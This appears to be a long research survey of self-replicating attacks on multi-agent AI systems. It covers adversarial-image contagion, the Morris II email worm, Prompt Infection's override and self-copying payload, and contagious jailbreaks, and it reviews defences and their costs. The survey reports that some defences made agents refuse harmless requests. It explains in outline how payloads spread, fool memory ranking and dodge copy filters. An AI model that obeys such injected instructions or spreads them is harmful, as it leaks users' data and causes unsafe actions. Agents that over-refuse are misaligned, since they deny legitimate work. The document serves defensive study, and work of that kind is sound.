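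In this simulation, an agent recovers only when newer pictures push the adversarial image out of its album, because agents do not notice or delete it. An agent answers in about half the rounds and receives one picture each time, so a picture stays in an album of ten for about 20 rounds. The recovery rate γ is therefore about 0.05 per round.

Under these rules, an ordinary picture is exactly on the threshold. The search program picks it about one time in ten, so β is 0.1, and each copy produces one new copy on average before it drops out. A picture that the program picks more often than average will tend to spread, and one that it always picks will produce ten copies. To meet the condition β ≤ 2γ, a defence has to make the program pick the adversarial image no more often than an ordinary picture, or remove the image sooner.

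Gu and colleagues found that cutting albums from ten pictures to two reduced the share of agents currently infected at round 16 from 78–90 per cent to 44–56 per cent, depending on the version of the adversarial image. Infecting 90 per cent of agents took about 23 rounds instead of 17 or 18. The attack worked slightly better with six pictures than with ten, because a larger album contains more ordinary pictures that compete with the adversarial image. Lengthening the record of past exchanges from 3 to 15 made little difference.

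The equation also fits the short albums poorly. A picture stays in an album of two for about four rounds, so γ should be about 0.25, and infection should level off at 50 per cent even with a perfect image. In the experiment it passed 90 per cent, probably because γ does not stay constant. An agent loses the image only after receiving enough clean pictures, which become rare once most of the agents asking questions are carriers. The threshold therefore describes the start of an outbreak better than its later stages. A defence strong enough to stop the first few infections might fail to clear a population in which the image is already widespread.

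### When the image spread but the harm did not

The attack sometimes failed when the changes to the picture were very small, such as a border four pixels wide. Gu and colleagues examined three such failures. The infection grew very slowly in one, rose and then suddenly collapsed in another, and stayed low throughout in the third. In all three, the search program kept picking the image and the agents kept passing it on, but the carriers mostly stopped producing the exact harmful sentence, probably because their conversations had drifted away from the 512 samples used to make the image.

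An operator who checked only what the agents said would have thought the infection was over, even though the image was still in most of the albums. The agents carrying it were not necessarily harmless, because many still wrote something close to the target, with a few words replaced or an irrelevant question about the colour of the sky added at the end. The strict test counted these answers as clean. When Gu and colleagues also counted answers that overlapped heavily with the target, the infection rates were higher, so some of the apparent recovery came from how they measured it.

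### Mixing different models

Both groups that reran the attack gave every agent the same model, and both note that this makes the spread easier. But when Gu and colleagues ran half the agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, almost all the agents of both kinds were still infected by the end.

However, the attacker had used both models to make the image, and later tests by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that adding more models to the search makes it only slightly harder. A mixture of models that the attacker can download is therefore weak protection. Gu and colleagues did not run the more interesting test, which would add a model that the attacker could not use in the search.

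Even that model might protect only its own agents. The search program selects which picture an agent sends, and every agent in the mixed population used CLIP for this. An agent with an unfamiliar model would probably still pass on the adversarial image without saying anything harmful itself, much like the agents in the failed attacks.

To slow the image itself, an operator would have to vary the search programs too. If half the agents used a program that treated the image like any other picture, and albums held ten pictures, each copy held by a vulnerable agent would produce ten new copies and each copy held by a protected agent would produce one. The average would be 5.5, still far above the threshold. If protected agents never sent the image on, it would die out only if vulnerable agents made up no more than a tenth of the population.

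Research on ordinary epidemics suggests the same. *Multi-strain SIS dynamics with coinfection under host population structure* (2026) proves that, for a given R0, an infection settles at a lower level when members of a population differ in how easily they catch or spread it than when they are all alike. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) finds that such differences can also make the infection spread faster at the start. Diversity can thus reduce the number of infected agents, but it prevents an outbreak only if it also brings R0 below one.

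### How realistic the other assumptions are

The attacker in *Agent Smith* needs the weights of the agents' model and of CLIP, along with some sample conversations. Wu and colleagues consider an attacker who adds their own agent to an open system, and who would know these things if all the agents were built alike. To attack a closed model, the image would have to be made on a different model and still work. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports that altered pictures and text made on one older model also caused both open and closed models to give wrong yes-or-no answers. Causing such errors is much easier than making an agent repeat a chosen sentence in every conversation, and the evidence on whether image jailbreaks in general transfer between models is mixed.

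The agents also store every picture unchanged, whereas many real platforms resize and compress the pictures they receive. Gu and colleagues simulated this by randomly resizing, flipping and compressing the image. The infection rate still reached about 90 per cent, though it then fluctuated. They had prepared the image for these changes and allowed larger alterations to it, so the test shows that an attacker who expects such processing can overcome it. A system that kept only written descriptions of pictures would be harder to infect, because the altered pixels would never reach the next agent.

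The models are old, and Gu and colleagues made them unusually predictable by having them always choose the most probable word. Ma and colleagues still used LLaVA-1.5 for their main experiments in 2026, but also tested their defence on newer open models. None of the three studies tested the attack on a commercial model. A newer model might well refuse to repeat the harmful sentence, but the search program could still choose the picture.

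The speed of the spread depends most on the assumption of random pairing, which lets any agent meet any other in the next round. Real teams have fixed roles. If each agent could write only to the next one in a line, an infection starting at one end would reach at most one new agent per round, and infecting a million agents would take a million rounds. Most real systems lie between these extremes. *Outbreak dynamics and population vulnerability in stochastic epidemic models on networks* (2026), a study of human disease, finds that outbreaks are generally smaller in networks than in evenly mixed populations with the same R0. They also often end before enough people are immune to prevent another, so a second outbreak can follow a small first one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack and their defence have been tried in only one kind of environment, and that both would need changes to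 work in other systems.

A more recent experiment shows that the spread can be uneven when agents choose what to read. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 318 agents became infected over 12 runs, and 53 per cent of them never infected another agent. Late infection explains only part of this, because 43 per cent of the agents infected at least about 20 steps before the end also infected nobody. The most prolific fifth of infected agents caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly, and each was the most-read agent in its run. An average transmission rate does not show these differences. An operator who cannot check everything agents share could prevent a disproportionate amount of the spread by checking what the most-read agents share.

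## 2024: text prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent

*The Wolf Within* and *Agent Smith* relied on adversarial images, which an attacker makes with access to the weights of the agents' model. A month later, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described an attack that spreads between email assistants as plain text. It can start with a single email, and the attacker does not need access to the model behind the assistants. Cohen and colleagues named it Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

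### The email worm

When an email arrives, the assistants in these experiments search their user's sent and received emails for similar ones and use those to write a reply, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

The attacker's email begins with ordinary text, followed by a prompt. The prompt includes a jailbreak, which gets the model to obey the rest. The rest includes instructions to copy the entire prompt into whatever the model writes and to carry out a harmful task, such as listing private details from the other emails.

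Suppose the attacker sends this email to Ana, whose assistant stores it. A week later Ben writes to Ana about something similar, and the search returns the attacker's email along with some of Ana's real correspondence. The model follows the prompt, so Ben receives a reply that contains a copy of the prompt and private details about Ana's contacts. Ben's assistant stores the reply, and the same thing can happen when Carla writes to Ben, all without anyone clicking on anything.

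The store keeps the attacker's email word for word, but the prompt reaches Ben only if the model copies it into its reply. The attacker has little control after sending the first email. The assistant replies to whoever wrote to it, so the private details go to Ana's contacts and not to the attacker. In a January 2025 revision of the paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore say the leak is meant to embarrass the users.

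The March version also included a worm that used an adversarial image. The image made LLaVA classify an advertisement as something to forward instead of spam, and the assistant then forwarded it immediately. Making the image required the model's weights, whereas an attacker could start the text worm from a jailbreak already posted online.

### How often it infects a new assistant

For the March version, Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 50 emails from one author's account. They counted the prompt as copied only if the reply repeated it word for word, but counted the theft as successful if the reply contained even one private detail.

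Retrieving more emails made the search more likely to find the attacker's email, but made Gemini less likely to copy the prompt and leak data. When the search returned 5 to 15 emails, Gemini always copied the prompt and leaked something, but the attacker's email was among the results only 5 to 10 per cent of the time. When the search returned 35 to 50 emails, the attacker's was among them 65 to 100 per cent of the time, but with so much text to process, Gemini copied the prompt and leaked data in at most 30 per cent of cases. The worm did best with 20 to 30 emails. Cohen and colleagues estimate that it would then infect a new assistant once in every two to five emails received.

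For a larger test in the revision, Cohen and colleagues took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the American energy company whose emails are a standard research collection, and added the attacker's email to each mailbox. The assistant ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. When it retrieved 20 emails to help it reply to an email or expand a draft, the worm succeeded about one time in five. The worm succeeded less often when the assistant wrote a new email from only a subject line, because the subject lines did not resemble the attacker's email.

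The opening of the email strongly affected how often the search retrieved it. When the search returned 70 per cent of the mailbox, it included the email 77 per cent of the time if the email began with Wikipedia's first paragraph about Enron, but only 20 per cent of the time if it began with a friendly greeting. An attacker who knows where the victims work can therefore write an email that their assistants will retrieve more often.

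These rates depend on the mailboxes being very small. A search that returns 20 of 100 emails will include an average email a fifth of the time, so the attacker's email was probably not much easier to find than any other. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, the same search would include an average email once in 500 tries. The attacker would have to match the victim's correspondence much more closely or send many emails. On the other hand, the assistants in these experiments never delete anything, so an infected mailbox stays infected.

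The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. If one in five emails compromises a new assistant, that would take about 100 emails, which is plausible for a busy office worker but not for most people.

A person who reads the assistant's drafts before sending them would also notice something wrong, because both the prompt and the leaked details are visible in the email, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could hide the prompt with invisible characters, but the leaked details would still be visible. The worm is therefore most dangerous where assistants send replies without anyone checking them.

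*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) later reproduced the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, several months after the worm.

### Copying over twenty hops

A model that copies a prompt once may still garble it the next time. To test this, Cohen and colleagues arranged the 20 Enron employees in 50 random orders and passed the worm down each chain. Each employee's assistant received the previous assistant's email, along with emails from its own store, and wrote a new email to the next assistant.

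The worm was still copying itself and leaking data more than 90 per cent of the time at hop 11. By hop 20 the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 per cent, depending on how many emails the model had to read. A 90 per cent rate after 11 hops means about 99 per cent of copies survived each hop. At that rate, about 82 per cent would have survived all 20 hops, so the losses seem to have sped up, perhaps because small copying errors accumulated.

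The rate depended heavily on the model. When the model had ten emails to read, the rate stayed close to 100 per cent throughout for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64 per cent by hop 20 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an average loss of only about 2 per cent per hop.

However, this test skipped the search step. Cohen and colleagues put the worm among the retrieved emails at every hop, so the results show how well models copy the prompt, but not how often a search would retrieve it. With a one-in-five chance of success at each email, the worm spreads because an infected assistant writes many emails, though most of them don't contain the worm.

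Exact copying also makes the worm easier to catch. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each email the model writes with the emails it was given, using three standard measures of overlapping text. Ordinary replies share some words with the emails they draw on but rarely repeat long passages. The filter caught every worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5 per cent of clean emails.

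The filter did less well on a different collection, Hillary Clinton's emails, where it ranked a random infected email above a random clean one between 79 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the measures used. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knows about the filter and asks the model to reword the prompt slightly at each hop, although a reworded prompt may stop working.

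### The four parts of Prompt Infection

The email worm spreads between assistants that do the same job for different people. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) describes a text attack that spreads within a single team of agents with different roles and tools. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a study of how prompt injections have developed into a form of malware, lists both as AI worms, along with AgentHopper, a December 2025 attack on AI coding assistants.

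The attacker hides one prompt in a web page, PDF or email that the team will read. The prompt has four parts:

- The override tells the agent to disregard its original instructions.
- The task says what each agent should do, depending on its role and tools.
- The shared data is a note to which each agent can add before passing it on.
- The self-copying instruction tells the agent to include the whole prompt in its message to the next one.

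The shared data lets agents with different tools complete a theft together. In the invoice team, the reading agent would pick up the prompt from a web page and send it to the planner. If the planner could open the customer records, it would copy them into the note and forward everything to the coding agent, which would write and run a program to send the note to the attacker.

The prompt can also make the agents list their tools in the note, so the attacker does not have to know in advance how the team works. When the aim is to deceive the user with a scam or malicious link, the last agent leaves the prompt out of its answer, so the user sees only the harmful recommendation.

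### Full and partial message histories

Lee and Tiwari tested teams of different sizes with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read the document, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The researchers combined 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, malicious links and manipulated content) for 360 cases, and tested data theft separately. A theft succeeded only if the first agent was compromised, a second retrieved the data, and a third wrote the code to send it out. The other attacks succeeded if the final agent produced the harmful output and kept the prompt hidden.

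The version used for comparison left out the self-copying part. It told the first agent to repeat an instruction, so the second agent received it, but nothing told the second agent to pass it on.

In tests where every agent could read the team's full message history, self-copying raised the success rate for scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14 per cent with GPT-4o, and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. For data theft, self-copying helped in teams of three agents, but in larger teams the simpler attack did about 8 per cent better on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to reproduce the prompt made a complicated job harder.

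Copying adds little here, presumably because when every agent reads the same history, an instruction that appears in it once reaches them all.

In the other tests, each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it. The self-copying attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often, because it could end if just one agent failed to pass on the prompt. But the version without copying rarely got past the second agent, so it was almost useless for a theft that needs three agents.

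Partial histories therefore protect well against most attacks that aren't designed to copy themselves, but only modestly against those that are. They also save computation, because each agent has less to read. Lee and Tiwari themselves proposed labelling messages that come from agents, though the labels did little unless combined with other defences.

### Why the stronger model was not safer

The attack succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was the stronger model. Lee and Tiwari looked at why attacks failed and found that GPT-4o had "ignored" 66 per cent of the self-copying attacks, while GPT-3.5 had ignored 9 per cent.

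They describe these figures as shares of all attacks, but the chart breaks down the reasons for failure, so the figures are more likely to be shares of failed attacks. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored them, while GPT-3.5 had usually tried to carry them out and made a mistake, such as copying only part of the prompt, mixing it up with the user's request, or doing nothing useful.

On this reading, GPT-4o probably still ignored more attacks than GPT-3.5 did, unless attacks on GPT-4o failed less than about a seventh as often as attacks on GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 failed to carry out so many of the attacks it did not ignore that it was harder to compromise overall. Similarly, the email worm survives best with models that copy long passages accurately.

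Both models are long out of date, and developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions. But a current model that accepts such an instruction will carry it out with fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did.

### Towns where agents talk in pairs

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that held random conversations in pairs. They overwrote one agent's instructions with the attack and let it talk to the others. The agents shared no memory, so the prompt could spread only through conversation.

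Infecting every agent took an average of 4.7 turns in the town of 10, 6.3 in the town of 20, and about 10.7 in the town of 50. The number of infected agents grew almost exponentially and then levelled off. Lee and Tiwari conclude that the attack becomes more efficient in larger towns, because the time to infect every agent grows more slowly than the population, but this is also true of the image in *Agent Smith*.

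Each agent stored what it heard but could recall only three memories at a time. The memory system chose these by how relevant they were to the conversation, how recently the agent had last recalled them, and how important the language model had rated them on a scale from 1 to 10. An agent that did not recall the prompt would talk normally and not pass it on.

In the runs that infected every agent, the attack inflated its own importance score. Without the inflated score, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero. The prompt was just as persuasive to agents that read it, but too few agents recalled it.

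Recalling a memory also made it count as recent again, so a memory with a high importance score would tend to stay among the three. Inflating the score therefore makes carriers infect more of the agents they meet and take longer to lose the infection.

The attack could do this because the model that rated the memories also read the attacker's text. An independent rating might have stopped the spread, but Lee and Tiwari did not test one. As with the album in *Agent Smith*, whether the infection spreads depends heavily on the program that selects what an agent remembers.

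### Why ordinary attacks fade after a few hops

In *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (2024), Men, Cao and colleagues studied what happens when agents pass on an attack built for a single agent. One agent in their simulated town tries to convince all the others of a false claim, such as one about which restaurant is best. They call this a jailbreak, but the harm is misinformation, and safety training does not usually stop a model from recommending the wrong restaurant.

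All the agents ran Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and each had its own memory. In every round, neighbouring agents paired off and asked each other questions. The answering agent searched its memory for something relevant and wrote a reply, which the asking agent stored. After a number of rounds, Men and colleagues gave every agent a multiple-choice test. The attack success rate is the highest share of answers that matched the attacker's false claim at any point during 150 rounds.

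The single-agent attack attached to the false claim a string of text that an optimisation program had chosen to make the claim easier to find in a memory search. The attack's success rate was 97 per cent in a town of six agents, 69 per cent in a town of 20, and 32.25 per cent in a town of 100. Agents in the largest town gave the false answer about 13 per cent of the time even without an attacker, so the attack added only about 19 percentage points there.

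To find out why, Men and colleagues passed the message through a chain of agents and measured, after each step, how easily the search found it and how misleading it was. In the first step, the message ranked above correct information in the search. In the second, it ranked above only irrelevant information, and from the third step on it ranked above neither. The false claim lasted longer and was still somewhat misleading after six steps.

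This is because the agents answered in their own words. They repeated the claim about the restaurant but dropped the string attached to it, which did not sound like information. Without the string, other agents were less likely to find the claim.

This does not fully explain the result for 100 agents. If the attacker talks to one other agent per round, then in 150 rounds it can talk to each of the others about 30 times in a town of six, but only once or twice in a town of 100. Some of the fall in success must therefore come from keeping the number of rounds fixed, which left the attacker less time with each agent in the larger town.

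Men and colleagues countered the loss by adding a second optimised string, which makes the model reproduce the whole message instead of summarising it. With it, the search still found the message easily at all six steps, and success among 100 agents rose to about 85 per cent. The optimisation uses the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so unlike the email worm and *Prompt Infection*, this attack requires access to the model or one very like it.

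The email worm lasted much longer in its chain, even though nobody had optimised it. Its prompt contained a plain-language instruction to copy the prompt, and it ran on larger models that could follow such an instruction. But its test also assumed that every search found the worm, whereas failed searches stopped the message in Men and colleagues' experiment.

### What the topology changes

Men and colleagues compared three topologies with 20 agents. In the complete network, every agent could talk to every other, while in the line, each could talk only to the agents next to it. The star had several lines of agents joined at a central one, so the central agent was not directly connected to all 19 others. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over towns in which 1, 50 or 99 per cent of agents began with the correct answers.

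| Topology | No attacker | Attack without copying | Attack with copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17 | 69 | 91 |
| Line | 13 | 21 | 44 |
| Star | 14 | 20 | 39 |

The attack without copying barely worked in the line and star networks. The attacker could mislead its neighbours, but what they passed on was too weak to mislead many others, and the success rate stopped rising after about 40 rounds. In the complete network, the attacker could eventually talk to every agent, so the attack did not depend on other agents passing the message on.

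Copying roughly doubled the success rate in the line and the star, but the rate in each was still less than half that in the complete network. The attack also spread more slowly in the line and the star. When nearly all agents began with correct answers, the copying attack took 30 rounds to reach 30 per cent success in the complete network, 110 in the star and 130 in the line.

Correct information seems to have helped agents resist the copying attack in the sparser networks. In the line network, the attack's success rate fell from 56 per cent when almost no agents had the right answers to 31 per cent when almost all did. In the complete network, the rate rose from 80 to 99 per cent, which is hard to explain.

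The differences between individual settings may partly be chance. Every percentage for the 20-agent towns is a multiple of one ninety-fifth, as a single run with 19 victims and five questions would produce, so the small gap between the line and the star means little. Both differ much more from the complete network, and they do so in all three kinds of town.

The comparison also covers only one small model and does not separate results by the attacker's position. Position should matter most in the star, where a compromised agent at the centre would have a neighbour on every line, while one at the outer end of a line would have only one neighbour.

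Limiting which agents can talk to each other gives an attack fewer routes and forces it through more hops. The extra hops give more protection when the attack loses more at each one. An attack that fades within three hops will not get far along a line of agents, but one that loses only 1 or 2 per cent per hop, as the email worm did when the search always found it, could pass through a line of 20 most of the time. A shared message history removes this protection, because an agent can read a payload that none of its neighbours has passed on.

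## 2024 to 2025: warnings, message labels and planted memories as protection

Limiting which agents can talk to each other slows an attack, but agents that work together need some connections. The first defences against spreading attacks left the connections in place and changed what each agent reads, so that it would recognise the payload and refuse it. Some labelled messages from other agents, and others added a warning or a false memory. With all of these defences, an agent watching for attacks may also refuse legitimate requests that seem odd.

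### Labels on messages from other agents

Lee and Tiwari, whose self-copying prompt spread through teams of GPT agents, also proposed a defence called *LLM Tagging*. The software that runs the team puts the sending agent's name before each message, so the next agent can see that it came from another agent and not from the user.

The label alone, which identifies who wrote a message but doesn't say how to treat it, reduced the attack success rate by only 5 per cent. Lee and Tiwari note that ordinary prompt injections also work when a model is told where a text came from, for example that it is an email.

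Lee and Tiwari then combined the label with defences that other researchers had designed for outside content such as web pages. *Marking* inserts a special symbol into text from other agents. The *instruction defence* tells agents never to change the user's instructions, and the *sandwich defence* repeats those instructions before and after each message from another agent. With the label, the attack success rate was 0 per cent for marking, 3 per cent for the instruction defence and 16 per cent for the sandwich defence. Without it, 76 per cent of attacks succeeded against marking and nearly all succeeded against the sandwich defence. The combinations probably work because a rule about protecting the user's instructions only helps an agent that can tell which text came from the user.

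The 0 per cent result may not hold against attacks designed to get around the defences. Marking alone also stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari changed the format of their prompt to get past it. They describe no similar attempt against marking and labels together, and they acknowledge that automatically generated prompts might get past the labels. In tests on single agents, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that marking and sandwich defences let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks, but over 95 per cent of attacks that a search program had adapted to them.

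A label may be more effective if it includes a warning. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) compared three programs for running agents, using the same five models and three attacks in each. In Hermes, which labels a message from an outside agent as coming from an untrusted source, the models refused 69 per cent of the attacks. They refused 35 per cent in OpenClaw, which only notes that the message came from another agent, and 46 per cent in Claude Code, which adds no label.

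These programs differ in other ways too, so Han also changed the label within Hermes. With the original warning, the agent refused one attack in all 20 runs, but with a neutral label the attack succeeded in 60 per cent of runs. Han chose the attack and model for which the three programs had differed most, so the warning probably matters less in other cases. Similar warnings on tools and stored memories also raised refusals to 100 per cent. Before that, the attack had succeeded 95 per cent of the time through a tool and 35 per cent through a memory. All these runs contained an attack, so they don't show how often a warned agent would refuse a legitimate request.

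### A laboratory with one compromised agent

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both the protection and its drawbacks. They simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents worked to improve the crystal quality of a porous material. Atlas, the manager, assigned the work, and Deng, the technician, wrote code for the laboratory's robot. The other five covered literature searches, modelling, equipment design, data analysis, and advice on chemistry and safety.

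After the agents had processed two messages, the attacker sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. The five excluded Atlas, who had authority over the others, and Deng, who would probably have carried out the instruction without spreading it. The attacker gave a false reason, such as an emergency or a client's order, for mixing chemicals that would explode, and told the agent to inform the rest of the team. Peigné and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the instruction and used each three times, giving 36 runs for every combination of model and defence. A defence failed if any agent ran code to make the robot mix the chemicals. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the code for this.

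In one run without a defence, the attacker's instruction went to Faraday, the chemistry adviser, which passed it to Curie, the modelling agent. Curie told Atlas that it was redirecting resources to the new task, and Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot and follow the safety protocols. Deng then ran the code.

The instruction took three hops to reach Deng, and the agents reworded it on the way. Peigné and colleagues found that most of the spread happened through reworded versions like this one, not exact copies. A filter that looks for copied passages, like the one for the email worm, would probably have missed the instruction. A label naming Atlas as the sender would have been accurate but not much use, since Deng was supposed to take orders from Atlas.

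### Instructions and vaccines

Peigné and colleagues tested four defences, each applied to all seven agents. Two were short safety instructions in the system prompt. The *passive* instruction told agents to watch for jailbreaks and keep to their normal rules. The *active* one also told them to alert the other agents.

The other two were *vaccines*, false records that Peigné and colleagues put at the start of each agent's memory. A vaccine contains a malicious message and the agent's supposed reasoning and response. In one passive vaccine, the agent receives an order to flood the laboratory to test the drains, and ignores it. In one active vaccine, Atlas asks the agent to have the robot send the microscopes to an outside address. The agent suspects that someone has hijacked Atlas and warns a colleague.

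None of the four defences mentioned explosions or mixing chemicals, so the agents had to apply a general lesson to a new case. A vaccine, which is a planted memory of refusing a strange order, may work differently from an instruction because language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. The memory gives the agent an example to follow. With only an instruction, the agent has to decide for itself what counts as suspicious.

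In one run with active vaccines, the attack still compromised Edison, the equipment designer, which sent an urgent message to Atlas. Atlas did not follow it and instead asked Bohr, the literature specialist, to report any unusual activity. Bohr passed this warning on, and the attack spread no further.

### Protection and cooperation, model by model

To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from runs without an attack, each with a history of seven messages. They gave every agent six harmless but unusual requests, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent followed each one. This made 180 trials for every combination of model and defence.

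In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of runs without an explosion, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the agents followed.

| Model | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
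| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Average | 77 / 88 | 87 / 54 | 88 / 60 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

(The averages here are for the five models shown. Peigné and colleagues give slightly different averages for cooperation, probably because theirs include a sixth model. Their total of 5,400 trials fits six models, not five.)

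The active vaccine gave the best average protection, but it beat the instructions by only four or five runs out of 180, which could easily be chance. The difference in cooperation was much larger. Both instructions made agents refuse many more harmless requests, while neither vaccine noticeably changed average cooperation.

Agents with the active instruction followed slightly more harmless requests on average than agents with the passive one, and the active vaccine barely reduced cooperation. Peigné and colleagues write that active resistance usually reduces cooperation, but their own results do not support this. Cooperation depended instead on whether the defence was an instruction or a memory.

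The averages also hide large differences between models. The passive vaccine had no effect on GPT-4o mini, while the active one cut its explosions from 18 to 5 in 36 runs. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions rose from 5 without a defence to 10 with the passive instruction and 12 with the active one. Chance may explain part of this increase, but an operator can't assume a warning will help every model.

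*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites the averages as evidence that vaccines protect a team while preserving cooperation. This is a fair summary, but the passive vaccine gave the May version of GPT-4o no protection and the August version complete protection, so an operator would have to retest a vaccine after every model update.

### What one warning cost

The trade-off was clearest with the August version of GPT-4o. Without a defence, the laboratory exploded in 7 of 36 runs. With the active instruction it never exploded, though 36 runs are too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 8 per cent. But the instruction also raised the agents' refusals of harmless requests from 15 to 150 out of 180.

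The instruction prevented about 19 explosions per 100 attacks and caused 75 extra refusals per 100 harmless requests. If one unusual request in a thousand were an attack, the instruction would cause nearly 4,000 extra refusals for every explosion it prevented. That might be acceptable for a laboratory that handles explosive chemicals, but probably not for a team that converts invoices.

With this model, the passive vaccine also prevented every explosion, and the agents refused no more harmless requests than they did without a defence. With the active vaccine, cooperation was just as high, but two explosions occurred. The instruction led to more refusals than the passive vaccine, with no visible extra protection.

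These figures measure how often the attack reached its goal, not how far it spread. An attack could compromise several agents without causing an explosion, and because any agent could run code, an explosion could happen without the instruction spreading. Peigné and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the agents' reactions to the attack. Both kinds of defence reduced the number of messages from compromised agents by up to 2.8, presumably an average per run.

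### What the cooperation test leaves out

All six harmless requests sounded dangerous. One asked the agent to assess how toxic industrial solvents are to aquatic life, and another asked about lethal concentrations of cleaning products in the air. An agent that has just read a warning about jailbreaks might reasonably hesitate over these, especially since they have nothing to do with making porous materials, so the test probably exaggerates how much the instructions would disrupt ordinary work. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that following odd requests is only a proxy for cooperation, and they did not measure whether the defenses made the teams worse at their job.

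The results also depend heavily on each request, because there are only six. A different response to one of them can change a model's cooperation rate by 17 percentage points.

The test of the vaccines may also have been too easy. The malicious messages in the printed vaccines all begin with "URGENT" or "CRITICAL", and many of the attacks have a similar tone, while the harmless requests were calm. The vaccines may have taught agents to distrust urgent orders, which the test would not have revealed. In one of the active vaccines, the agent even doubts a human's order to evacuate the laboratory over possible contamination, an order that a real laboratory would want its agents to take seriously.

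Active defences could also spread false alarms. An agent that mistakes a legitimate request for an attack will warn other agents, which may then become overcautious too. Peigné and colleagues tested one agent at a time, so they could not have seen this happen.

### Whether the cost is inherent

The vaccine results suggest that protection does not have to reduce cooperation, at least against simple attacks. The instructions' effect on cooperation also varied widely by model. The active instruction lowered cooperation by 4 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 75 with the August version of GPT-4o, so at least part of the reduction came from how particular models responded to the warning.

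There seems to be no direct replication on newer models. Papadopoulos and colleagues found in 2026 that a brief warning made agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas, but this is evidence only about the protection, not its drawbacks.

Two other studies from 2026 give indirect evidence about how much such protection interferes with agents' work. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested a team of agents that used trust labels to judge content from websites. With its full defence, the team completed 56 of 80 tasks under one type of attack, compared with 61 of 80 when there was no attack. The difference could be due to chance, but with so few tasks, the true loss could be as large as 20 percentage points. The tasks were also more ordinary than the odd requests that caused trouble in the laboratory.

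*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that did each other favours in ways that bypassed the intended workflow. Penalties for harm and feedback about consequences could reduce harmful favours without ending cooperation entirely. This is weak evidence that safeguards no longer reduce cooperation, because the study involved no attacker and cooperation may still have fallen considerably.

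Vaccines may also be less effective against stronger attacks. Peigné and colleagues used only simple attacks and say that stronger ones need testing. Mia and colleagues tested a similar defence, which puts examples of refusals in the model's input, on a single agent. The defence stopped three kinds of jailbreak completely, but two others still often succeeded. The success rate of AutoDAN, which automatically evolves readable jailbreaks, fell only from 76 to 66 per cent. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming problems, fell from 62 to 46 per cent.

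Some trade-off between safety and cooperation will probably remain as long as agents have to judge messages by how suspicious they seem. By the time the attack reached Deng, it looked like a normal order from the manager, and an agent wary enough to refuse it would refuse many real orders too. Deng could instead have refused because the mixture would explode, so a model that knows more chemistry could be both safer and more cooperative in this laboratory. That knowledge would not help when the agent carrying out an attack has no way to see the harm.

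## 2025 to 2026: finding infected agents and restoring them

Warnings and vaccines rely on each agent to judge the messages it receives. Other defences look for agents that are already infected, then isolate them, replace them or clean their memory. This brings new risks. The defences may isolate an uninfected agent or fail in a team whose topology differs from those used in training, and an attacker may learn to avoid them. If the detector is itself a language model that reads the agents' messages, the payload may compromise it too.

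### Detection on the message graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks the whole team after every round of conversation. The program represents the team as a graph, with each agent as a point and each channel from one agent to another as a line. A small language model turns everything each agent has said and every message sent along a line into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.

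A graph neural network then updates each agent's list, using the messages the agent received and the lists of the agents that sent them. After two updates, an agent's list also reflects agents two hops away. A final calculation turns the list into a probability that the agent is compromised. Wang and colleagues trained the network on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, and the researchers knew which agents were the attackers.

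When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it removes the agent's outgoing connections for the next round, so the agent can receive messages but can't send any. In the invoice team, this would stop a compromised planner from infecting the coding agent, but it would also stop the work, because no other agent gives the coding agent its tasks.

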